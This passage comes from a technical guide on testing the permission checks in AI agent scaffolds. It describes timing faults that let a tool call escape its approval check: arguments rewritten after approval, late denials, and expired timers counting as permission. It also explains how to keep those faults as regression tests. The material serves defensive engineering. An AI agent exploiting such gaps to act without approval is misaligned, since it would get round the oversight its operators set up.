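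Read-only tools are the other good candidates. The scaffold can start a file search and its check together, withhold the search result from the model until the check finishes, and discard the result if the check denies the search. If the search takes 2 seconds and the check 0.6, the agent waits 2 seconds instead of 2.6. The test delays the denial until the search has finished and confirms that the result doesn't appear in the model's next prompt.

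Some tools that look read-only have outside effects. A web request sends the requested address to the remote server, and that address may contain private data. A database query can slow the database for other users. Developers should classify each tool by what it can do outside the scaffold, and make the agent wait if they aren't sure.

### Keeping the failure as a test

When a scheduler or simulator finds a failure, the developer should save what is needed to repeat it: the seed, the version of the code and its libraries, the settings and any injected faults. A seed alone soon stops being useful, because adding one task or one random delay makes the same seed produce a different order. A list of named steps, such as "check arguments, rewrite arguments, start tool", stays useful longer because it describes the order that matters.

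A good repair can make the saved order of steps impossible to replay. Once the check and the start are a single step, the harness can no longer put the rewriting step between them. If it silently picks another order, the test passes without testing anything. The harness should report that it could not follow the saved order, then try every remaining position of the rewriting step.

Developers should also put the old fault back and confirm that the test fails. For *changed after approval*, this means restoring the separate check and adding the pause before the call uses the original arguments. Adding only a pause to the repaired code would not bring the fault back, because the tool uses a private copy of the arguments. For *late denial*, the developer removes the wait, and for the timeout, the developer makes an expired timer count as permission again. If the test still passes with any of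 these changes, it isn't testing the repair.

Khan ran this kind of comparison for three of the repairs, using the same deliberately unfavourable schedules with and without each one. The unprotected versions failed in all 1,000 runs and the protected ones in none. For two of the repairs, Khan also checked that the protected versions had not succeeded by dropping effects. A scaffold test likewise needs to check for eventual progress.

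A small stand-in for the old version can stay in the test code. The automated tests run both versions after every change, and the build fails if the repaired version breaks the safety property or the old one stops breaking it. If the old one stops breaking the property, it is usually because somebody has changed the harness and the dangerous order no longer occurs.
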